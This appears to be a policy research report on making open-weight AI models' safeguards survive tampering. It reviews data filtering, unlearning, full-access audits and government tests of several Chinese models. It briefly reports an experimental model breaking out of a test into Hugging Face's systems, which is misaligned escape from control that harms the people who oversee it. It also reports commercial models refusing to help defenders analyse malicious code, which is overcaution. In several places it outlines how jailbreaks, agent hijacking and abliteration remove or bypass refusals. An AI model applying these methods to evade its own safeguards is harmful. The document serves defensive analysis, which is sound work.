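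### The case for full-access audits

In a full-access audit, outside testers may change the model's weights as well as prompt it. Prompting alone tests the model with all its original safeguards in place, but an attacker will use an altered copy. AISI therefore calls it "a crucial step" to measure what an open-weight model can do after adversarial fine-tuning.

Data curation reduces the risk of releasing a model, and an audit measures the remaining risk so the developer can decide whether to release it. A developer who filters data without testing the model may have little idea how well the filter worked. OpenAI learned only by testing gpt-oss that its filter seemed to have had little effect.

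The concern that outside access might leak a model's weights is a weak objection from a developer who is about to release them to everyone, though a company that keeps its weights private can raise it. More seriously, an audit, like the attacks in the filtering study, gives only a lower bound on what a model might do.

Outsiders can run the same tests after a release, but by then the results cannot affect the decision to publish. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and some hinder such tests with legal terms or technical obstacles.

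AISI has a stake in the two methods it ranked highest, filtering and audits, since it helped to run the filtering study and testing models is a large part of its work. The evidence for filtering has also become more mixed since AISI tested it on protein models. The case for audits still holds, because if filtering is less durable than AISI hoped, developers have more reason to find out what an attacker could recover.

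### The checklist, and what developers report now

AISI also wrote an example of a voluntary checklist of questions that a developer could use to summarise how it managed the risks of a particular open-weight release. A standard set of questions makes omissions easier to notice than in an ordinary technical report, where few readers would see that tampering tests had been left out.

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models or model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Documentation for six mentioned curating data for safety, two of them in three sentences or fewer, and some of the six described safety fine-tuning instead of filtering. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. Documentation for all ten omitted tamper-resistant training, staged deployment and model provenance. Among the image and video models commonly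 used for deepfakes, only FLUX and Wan2.x had documentation that mentioned curating data for safety. Some developers may do more than they document, but outsiders cannot tell.

### Sixteen open problems

The same survey, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, lists 16 unsolved technical problems. Four of its 22 authors give AISI as an affiliation: Robert Kirk, Geoffrey Irving, Andrew Strait and Yarin Gal. The list leaves out content filters and other tools that a user can easily disable, as well as non-technical measures such as customer checks.

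| Category | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training-data curation | Which kinds of harm it works for; how to extend it to more languages, media and larger models; how abilities arise from the contents of the data |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
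| Tampering tests | How to build common benchmarks; which modifications a worst-case test should include; how to find the most informative attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged deployment | Whether attackers can reconstruct the part of a model that its developer withholds; how to make such divided models fast and cheap; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
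| Model provenance | How to make watermarks survive modification; how to trace models' ancestry at scale; how to prove the way someone trained a model |

Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". The survey does not define how onerous that is, and the answer depends on the attacker's alternatives. An attacker would not spend more on removing a safeguard than it would cost to train a comparable model from scratch, and would not bother removing it if a similar model without the safeguard were free to download. A durable safeguard on one model is therefore worth much less if equally capable models lack one.

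### Problems with training data

Researchers have filtered training data on several subjects with very different results, and Casper and colleagues find it hard to work out why. Developers often don't document how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering. Better reporting would help, but a rule that predicts how well filtering will work on a subject nobody has tried would be a more impressive advance. Hacking would be a good test of such a rule because the effect of filtering there is still unclear.

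Filtering the training data of a large commercial model raises further difficulties. The web contains text in many languages, and a blocklist of English technical terms would miss most papers in Chinese or Russian. A filter that works for a small model may also fail for a large one. Developers may discover this only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch. They need a way to predict before the main run, using little compute, whether a filter will work.

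The hardest of the three questions about data is whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text. Filters usually judge documents one at a time, but a model trained on all of them can sometimes infer things that no single document states. If this happens often with dangerous subjects, even a filter that caught every harmful document would leave gaps. Casper and colleagues want to know how much harmless text a model would need to develop these abilities, how good that text would have to be, and whether the answers change as models grow. They think researchers will learn most by applying realistic filters to frontier models, which few people outside the large companies can afford to do.

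### Problems with training against tampering

Nobody has thoroughly compared all the main types of unlearning. Some remove selected weights, some add noise to the model's activations, and others simulate an attacker during training. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or running tamper-resistance training for much longer, possibly during pretraining. *DETER* later tested a similar approach during pretraining on small models.

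They also suggest studying models whose training data was filtered to exclude a subject. Because these models never learned the subject, examining them might help researchers design a training method that leaves an already trained model in the same state. Such a method would be much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that training after pretraining might never deeply remove some knowledge.

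A defence would show clear progress if it withstood varied attacks from an independent team for thousands of steps, instead of several hundred, without making the model worse at other things.

Another approach is to give a model false beliefs about a dangerous procedure. EleutherAI's attempt brought no clear benefit, and other methods don't reliably produce consistent beliefs. A model may repeat the false claim when asked in the expected way but give the true answer when the question is reworded. Changing one fact can also disturb others that depend on it. Casper and colleagues call for benchmarks to measure both problems.

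The open-book test gave filtered models the right passage, but a model working alone would have to find it. Human experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field, and the same may be true of language models. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and a long, realistic task. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would offer more protection than the open-book test suggests.

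### Problems with testing for tampering

The quality of a full-access audit depends on the attacks it uses, and researchers have not agreed on a standard set. Toolkits such as *TamperBench* include some attacks, but none yet covers everything an attacker might do. Researchers also differ on whether to measure an attack by the steps, tokens, computing or human effort it takes. Casper and colleagues warn that weak or inconsistent tests could encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that pass them.

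Most studies test only fine-tuning, although other changes can also weaken safeguards:

- Pruning deletes some of the model's weights.
- Quantization stores the weights less precisely, so that the model needs less memory.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models.
- Distillation trains another model to imitate the first.

Ordinary users routinely quantize and merge models, so a safeguard that fails under these changes would often fail by accident. Casper and colleagues write that nobody has yet used quantization or merging in adversarial tests of tamper-resistant methods.

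A worst-case test should remove the model's refusals and also try to make it more capable, because a small amount of fine-tuning or more time to reason can raise its performance well above what its developer advertised.

Testing a safeguard against every variation of an attack takes too much compute. Five choices each for the learning rate, number of steps, training algorithm and dataset make 625 combinations. If each took 34 GPU-hours, as the main attack on EleutherAI's filtered models did, the full set would take 21,250 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 15,600 needed to train one of those models. A short list of attacks that reliably came close to the worst result from the full set would be very useful. Researchers could look for one by running the full set on a few small models, though they would then have to check that the same attacks work best on large ones.

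A short list would also make the number of models easier to manage. Sites such as Hugging Face host far more models than anyone can test by hand and struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Provenance methods might reduce the work by grouping models that descend from the same original, so testers could concentrate on one or two from each group.

All of this assumes that tamper resistance can become strong enough to matter, which Casper and colleagues consider uncertain because fine-tuning is so cheap.

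### Partial releases and proof of training

The remaining problems concern releasing models gradually and tracking them afterwards. A developer could let users run most of a model on their own computers but keep a few layers on its own server, so that it could still monitor use and withdraw access. But the two parts must exchange information for every token, which slows the model, and attackers can easily reconstruct the withheld part if it is small. Nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent reconstruction.

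Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, would let a developer distribute an encrypted model while controlling who can use it. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many. Casper and colleagues expect both encryption and hardware locks, which tie a model to particular secure machines, to be useful for safety only in niche cases. Neither arrangement counts as an open-weight release, since users can't run the whole model independently, so they could at most be steps towards one.

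Proof of training could be more relevant to filtering. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it had left certain data out of a model's training, without revealing the data it used. Outsiders now have to take a company's word for this. But such a proof would take far too much computing today for a model with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data.

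### AISI's agenda and its grants

Casper and colleagues write that companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. The work is also unattractive to researchers, because it can require a large investment and even a successful method will resist only a limited amount of tampering. Public funding could pay for some of this work.

AISI has made safeguards for open-weight models an official priority. In March 2025, AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* named misuse of open-weight models as one of three main challenges for research on safeguards. The other two were misuse of hosted systems and attacks by third parties, such as hidden instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads. Two months later, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed unlearning and the filtering of pretraining data as possible answers for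 open-weight models, though AISI was still asking "whether feasible solutions exist".

The grants are less specific about open-weight models. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered academics and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, according to AISI's *Grants*. Business Wales lists its four themes as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Work on open-weight models would fit under safeguards, but the fund has no separate theme or budget for it. AISI received more than a hundred applications in the first three months and then revised the fund's priorities to match its research agenda more closely, which should have made it easier to propose work on open-weight models.

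Even the largest grant, worth about $270,000 at the time, would not have covered the $476,000 computing contract for the 2025 filtering experiment. AISI can provide extra computing in some cases, but without it the fund is better suited to research on unlearning or tampering tests, which can start from existing models.

AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the institute's larger grant programme, the Alignment Project, to risks from misaligned AI systems, so a project on stopping people from misusing open-weight models would not obviously qualify. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million from several funders and had chosen its first 60 projects.

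The clearest sign that AISI is spending money on the problem is its job advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, with most salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. The successful applicant would work on open-weight models that people use to make child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent. AISI wants to focus more on hosting sites, app stores and operating systems than on the companies that train the models. One proposed project would identify low-rank adapters made for producing abuse images, so that sites could block them at upload. This could make the modified versions harder to find, though it would not make the original models harder to modify.

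## What CAISI's guidance and model tests say about open-weight safeguards

CAISI gave its fullest advice on open-weight safeguards in January 2025, when it was still the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

### The draft guidance of January 2025

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) contains voluntary guidelines for preventing people from deliberately using AI models to cause serious harm. In response to comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft, the institute made the guidelines more useful to developers of open models and put more emphasis on marginal risk, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

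Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. A developer who judges releases by marginal risk will worry less about publishing a model if an equally capable one is already free to download. OpenAI made such a comparison before publishing gpt-oss.

Every release raises the baseline for the next one, so ten models in a row could each add a little to the one before and look acceptable, even if the total increase was large. The institute advises developers to update their estimates as circumstances change, but a developer who reaches a worse estimate after release can't take back the published weights.

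The draft covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that have dangerous capabilities or that someone could easily modify to have them. A model counts even if its safeguards currently block those capabilities, which is sensible for open-weight models. The minimum size excludes the models from EleutherAI's filtering experiment and the smaller version of Evo 2, though the institute acknowledges that people can also misuse small, specialised models.

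An appendix lists ways to reduce the risk. Four of them change the model itself: filtering the training data, refusal training, training that makes safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, and unlearning. The institute does not rank them or estimate how long they last. It warns that their effectiveness varies widely and that developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. It gives biological sequences and known abuse images as examples of data to filter out. The results from filtering scientific papers came seven months later.

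The institute also suggests that developers offer a model through their own servers before publishing the weights. It recommends that developers collect reports of misuse after publication and work with hosting sites against versions that people have modified for harmful purposes.

The draft's advice on testing is more demanding. Developers should try fine-tuning a model, as well as adjusting prompts and software, to find out the most it can do. When they test safeguards, they should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to direct access to the model's parameters. The institute also recommends this part of the draft to outside evaluators.

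NIST accepted comments until 15 March 2025 but does not appear to have finalised the document. As of late November 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news included later documents in the series but no final version of this one. The draft came out five days before President Trump took office, and the institute's name and remit changed in June. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a later draft released for comment, covers running automated tests of AI models.

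### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. By August 2026, Just Security had counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models. Three of the reports covered safeguards.

The first, announced in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

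CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an AI agent is working on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Hijacking endangers the person using the agent, so these results provide little evidence about whether that person could use the model to harm others.

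The gap between 94% and 8% shows that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse as released, but not that the American models had more durable safeguards. OpenAI had already brought refusals close to zero in gpt-oss, one of the American models in the evaluation, through further training, so someone who wanted an unrestricted model could have started from either gpt-oss or a DeepSeek model.

CAISI's next report, in December 2025, covered the capabilities and political censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but reported no safeguard tests. CAISI found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age, so weak safeguards would have had less effect than in a more popular model. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also included no safeguard tests.

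### GLM-5.2: refusing crude requests and writing exploits

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is its most detailed public test of safeguards. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its findings on 17 July. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

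For the first safeguard test, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyber-attacks, such as developing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) or evading common defences. Defenders have legitimate reasons to ask for many of the same things, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent each model the requests unaltered, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model.

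CAISI used other AI models to judge whether each answer fully complied with the request. It also checked how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer appeared in each response, since a model may agree to a request and then write nothing of value. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

This result is much better than DeepSeek's, though the jailbreaks were all publicly known and Z.ai could have trained the model to resist them. In its separate test of agent hijacking, CAISI also used an automated system to search for new attacks suited to each model, but it did not report doing this for the malicious requests.

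The second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a set of exercises by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model gets a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that has a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. The model then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the tasks.

Ten tasks is a small sample, and all ten concerned the same piece of software. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks at random would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of ten (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). But the result fits the first test if GLM-5.2 has learned to refuse requests that sound criminal rather than the work itself, in which case an attacker could get round the safeguard by leaving out the motive. CAISI similarly concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks unless the request is overtly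 malicious.

A stricter model would be less useful to defenders. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

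GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI keeps the questions private and publishes the results only as graphs. It scored how readily the models answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

CAISI tested the closed American models with the filters their developers apply to the public versions, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters, as someone running a private copy would. This is a fair comparison of what users can get, but it does not show whether GLM-5.2's trained refusals were weaker than those of the American models without their filters.

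### What a test with prompts leaves out

CAISI calls the results of these tests a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried only prompting and users can also remove a model's refusals. One way to do so, called abliteration, requires no dangerous training data. Someone compares the model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, finds the direction in which they differ, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations in that direction.

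CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so it had the access it needed to try removing the model's built-in safeguards. But it did not test any model with its safeguards removed.

A lower bound is more informative when it is high. If a model writes exploits whenever someone asks, an attacker needs no other method, so CAISI's finding about GLM-5.2 on this point is good evidence of a weak safeguard. The refusals of the 30 malicious requests are poor evidence that a safeguard is strong, because anyone with the weights can tamper with the model when prompts fail.

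Testing only with prompts could even rank two models' safety in the wrong order. Suppose one developer filters dangerous biology out of the training data but does little refusal training, while another leaves the biology in and trains the model to refuse. The filtered model might readily give wrong answers to CAISI's biology questions, and it would score worse than the other model because CAISI does not grade accuracy. After a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, however, the unfiltered model would probably be more dangerous.

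Tests that include fine-tuning, such as OpenAI's on gpt-oss and those in *TamperBench*, avoid some of these problems. They are also closer than CAISI's own published tests to the approach that CAISI's predecessor recommended in its 2025 draft.

CAISI's choice is defensible. Tampering worked on every model in *TamperBench*, so few people would doubt that someone could remove GLM-5.2's refusals, and another demonstration would add little. Resistance to prompts also still matters because many people use open-weight models through services that host them, where they can't change the weights. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

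But a tampering test can also measure how much the attack costs and what the model can do afterwards, which are much harder to predict. CAISI's biology results show that GLM-5.2 is fairly willing to answer, but not whether its answers would help anyone. CAISI could find out more by asking an abliterated copy the same questions and having biologists grade the answers. Fine-tuning the copy on relevant papers first would show how much further an attacker could get. CAISI could keep the sensitive details private, as it already does with its questions.

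### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the next leading Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

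The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. This matches the result for GLM-5.2, but the assessment did not include tests like the earlier ones with malicious requests and biology questions. The institutes focused more on the model's hacking ability. The table shows the main scores, with the exact ExploitBench percentages taken from The Decoder.

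| Model | ExploitBench | Average progress through a simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 28.5 of 32 steps |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 of 32 steps |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 of 32 steps |

ExploitBench, run this time with all 41 tasks, gives a model credit for each stage of an exploit it completes. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models reached it in 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 reached it in none. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its own report that month, three points lower than in the joint assessment, so the test conditions probably differed somewhat.

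The simulated attack, called "The Last Ones", takes place on a corporate network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results may not apply to a well-protected company.

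Kimi K3 also shows how much an estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline. It scored about eight points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, which was already free to download. The increase over the models available a year earlier would have been much larger.

The institutes had eleven days between the first release and the planned publication of the weights to report on the model before it became impossible to recall. To test a tampered version in that time, they would have needed Moonshot AI to share the weights early or run the modifications for them. The institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, by which time the weights were due to be public, but did not add a tampering test.

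Size may be another obstacle. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI has since published the weights and that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 processors. MeriTalk reports that NIST has looked for companies that could host and run open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations. The need for so much hardware would also deter many attackers from modifying Kimi K3 themselves, but one person who managed it could share the modified version with everyone else.

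### How far open models trail in hacking

The scores matter partly because closed models show what attackers will later be able to do with open ones. Until open models catch up, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this lag as preparation time.

AISI estimated how far two open models lagged behind closed ones by finding earlier closed models with similar scores. The scores came from 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others requiring a decade of security experience, and from longer attacks on simulated networks. CAISI made its own estimates for the same two models.

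| Open-weight model | AISI, short hacking tasks | AISI, "The Last Ones" | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Just under 7 months | 4 months in hacking, 6 months overall |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months | 8 months overall |

CAISI's figures combine many tests, using a method that psychologists developed for comparing exam candidates. It gives each model a capability c and each task a difficulty d on the same scale, and chooses the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. In the units of CAISI's graphs, the model's chance of solving the task is:

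p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − c)/400))

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall capability at 800 and that of GPT-5.5, a leading American model, at 1,260. Under the formula, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time. CAISI then estimates a model's lag in months by comparing its capability with that of earlier American models. Because the formula puts all tasks on one scale of difficulty, an overall score can hide a particular strength. When CAISI fitted hacking and overall capability separately, GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than overall.

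AISI's range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2. The lower figure is based on more tasks, and AISI considers the evidence from simulated networks weaker. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

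A lead of four months gives defenders time for little more than the most urgent repairs, especially in hospitals or factories that can't easily interrupt their work. Defenders have to find the flaws, write patches and persuade everyone who runs the affected software to install them, and attackers can exploit any system that stays online unpatched.

The closed models' effective lead may be even shorter, because CAISI measured their capabilities with the outer filters switched off, and most people can use only the filtered versions. An attacker blocked by those filters may already be better off with a somewhat weaker open model.

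Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of success.

AISI warned that its estimated lag might not apply to the large jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the lag did apply, open models would match those two between August and November.

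### GLM-5.3 and CAISI's later work

The first report of a match came in September, about five months after Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writes that an American AI developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. The finding needs confirmation from a more neutral source, because the committees argue for measures against Chinese AI and do not name the developer, which may compete with Z.ai. They also report that NIST identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

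The newest model was GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had suggested a similar release order in its draft.

The delay could do little to make the safeguards last. The House committees estimated that removing them from the published model would cost a few thousand dollars of computing. That is well above the tens of dollars Casper and colleagues gave for some attacks, perhaps because GLM-5.3 is much larger than the models in most tampering studies. A criminal group could still easily afford it. Two weeks of access would have a more lasting effect if defenders used it to find and repair flaws, because the patches would remain in place after the weights were published.

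CAISI has shown no sign of developing stronger safeguards itself. NIST's November 2026 list of CAISI news includes work on statistics, AI agent security and incident response, but no research on making safeguards survive tampering. By then the centre had been renamed again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists collaborative research on securing commercial AI among the centre's duties, which is broad enough to cover tamper-resistant training.

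## How international priority statements rank open-weight safeguards

Since 2025, several groups of experts have published statements on which AI risks are most serious and which research would reduce them. Governments and other funders can use them to decide what to pay for. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda, had one paragraph on making open-weight models resistant to tampering. A year later, its contributors named open-weight safety as one of three critical priorities.

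*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) set out a research agenda, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revised. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead summarises the evidence for governments, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced its second full edition. Only Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had experts score subjects and put them in a numbered order.

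| Statement | Who took part | How it orders its subjects |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | 96 experts, including an advisory panel from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN | Summary of evidence |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | More than 100 people from 11 countries | By type of research, without a ranking |
| Second International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | More than 100 experts, with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and organisations | Summary of evidence |
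| Second Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | More than 100 people from 13 countries | Three critical priorities, unnumbered |
| *AI Security Priorities*, 2026 | More than 20 experts | Two numbered top tens |

### One paragraph in the 2025 Singapore Consensus

The first Consensus came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. A committee of eight drafted it from earlier research agendas, including ones by AISI and NIST, and participants commented on the draft over several rounds. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese research institutes, all giving their personal views. Singapore's AI safety institute announced the result on 8 May and called it a "living document".

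Song and colleagues sorted the research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems in use. They did not rank the subjects, although the organisers of the Singapore Conference on AI had wanted to prioritise research areas as well as identify them.

Song and colleagues devote one paragraph to tampering in a main text of about 30 pages. They call the best available safeguards against it very limited, and say some researchers expect tamper resistance to also protect closed models from unforeseen attacks. If so, companies that never publish their weights would also have a reason to fund the research. Song and colleagues discuss tracing where modified models come from in a separate passage.

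Song and colleagues suggested research into changing how developers pretrain models and into teaching models harmless but incorrect information about dangerous subjects. They had no firm view on filtering pretraining data, because studies had found that harmful data sometimes made models safer and sometimes less safe.

Three months later, O'Brien and colleagues published tests of both ideas. Filtering biology out of the training data worked much better than adding false biology. These experiments must have taken months to prepare, so the Consensus probably did not prompt them. Casper, who led the attacks on the filtered models, was one of the five people who coordinated the writing of the Consensus, so the paragraph may partly reflect work already under way. The 2026 section on open-weight models does not repeat the suggestion about false information.

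### Why open-weight safety became a critical priority

Singapore held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026. A steering committee of 14 oversaw the new edition, with Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe three research priorities as critical because of events in the previous year:

- preventing the growing misuse of AI, especially for hacking, sexual images and biological weapons, and limiting the damage it does
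- making open-weight models safer as they approach the abilities of the best closed ones
- testing and controlling AI systems that may undermine human oversight

They do not number the three priorities, and they describe rounds of written and spoken feedback but no vote or scoring. They report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. Most contributors apparently accepted that open-weight safety belongs near the top, but it is impossible to tell how many would have put it first, or what they would have cut to make room for it.

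The main reason for the change is that open models have become more capable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open models trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. AISI puts the gap for hacking at 4 to 7 months, which is within that range. Companies have rated some of their closed models as a high risk for hacking or biological misuse and added protections that an open-weight developer cannot enforce.

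The contributors expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to spread within months, partly through open models. Two months later, the House committees' report on GLM-5.3 gave this prediction some support. The contributors also warned that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years. The evidence for this warning is weaker. Developers have said they can no longer rule out a high risk, but this is far from showing that a model would enable such an attack.

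An overview for policymakers divides the research into seven areas. One is open-weight safety, and three others also include work on it. The area on hacking includes tests of what open models can do after someone retrains them for harm, and the area on biological and chemical weapons includes unlearning that resists retraining. Under child safety, the contributors call for fine-tuning-resistant safeguards against fake nude images. A government that cared about only one of these harms would therefore have reason to fund some research on durable safeguards.

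### What the contributors recommend

The new section on open-weight models (2.2.5) covers data curation, tamper-resistant unlearning and worst-case testing. Much of its content comes from Casper and colleagues, who had set out 16 open problems in more detail.

The overview describes filtering as ["currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release"](Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), which fairly summarizes the comparisons with unlearning and circuit breaking. But readers could easily take this to mean that filtering is hard to remove, when attackers can weaken or undo it with few resources. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues are more careful in the longer section, where they cite the tenfold figure but add that nobody yet understands which abilities filtering works for or how to apply it at scale.

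That section omits the fact that a filtered model can use dangerous material someone puts in its prompt. This omission is surprising because the 2026 edition has a companion report on AI agents, which often search the web for information. A government that funded filtering based on this section might overestimate the protection filtering provides.

The contributors recommend testing how much harm an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning, before its developer releases it. They note that such tests are uncommon and that researchers do not know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Outside testers can do little with this recommendation unless developers give them early access, as AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 illustrates.

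Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also point out that safeguards cannot settle every decision about publishing weights. Publishing some models' weights might enable serious misuse, whatever the safeguards. Keeping other models closed could hold back science or concentrate power in a few companies, and some models might be dangerous whether open or closed. The contributors offer no method for deciding which description fits a particular model, though a developer would need one to act on this advice.

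### Filters that rival developers could share

The contributors use the term "area of mutual interest" for work that competing companies and countries can share without giving up much, as rival aircraft manufacturers do with safety information. One of their examples is a shared set of filters that would remove child sexual abuse material, instructions for biological weapons and similar content from pretraining data. They argue that filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from training on such material.

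If one developer adds a safeguard, people can switch to an equally capable model that lacks it. No developer can solve this problem alone, but shared filters would help. They would also save smaller developers the cost of building a good filter themselves.

The argument is strongest for abuse images, which are illegal in most countries and have no legitimate use in training. It is weaker for biology, because filters in practice also remove harmless research, and a company that sells to drug developers would want a narrower filter than one that sells to schools. Rivals might agree to remove instructions for weapons but still disagree about most of virology.

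A published filter could also help an attacker, who could run it over public web pages and keep the pages it rejects. The danger may be modest, since O'Brien and colleagues found that models learned less from such documents than from hand-chosen papers. Developers could reduce the danger further by sharing filters privately.

They would also need the right developers to take part. The contributors' listed affiliations include Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which made the Chinese models that CAISI tested. Even if those companies agreed to use a common filter, outsiders would have no affordable way to check whether they used it.

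### Preparing for safeguards to fail

Research on societal resilience was a short part of the chapter on control in 2025 and became its own chapter in 2026, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience means society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. The contributors say open-weight models need it more specifically because nobody can rely on prevention alone once the weights are public.

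The suggested measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing software flaws faster and giving defenders better AI tools. These measures do not depend on how a model behaves. For example, a DNA company can refuse to make a dangerous sequence whether the customer used a filtered model, an unfiltered model or a textbook.

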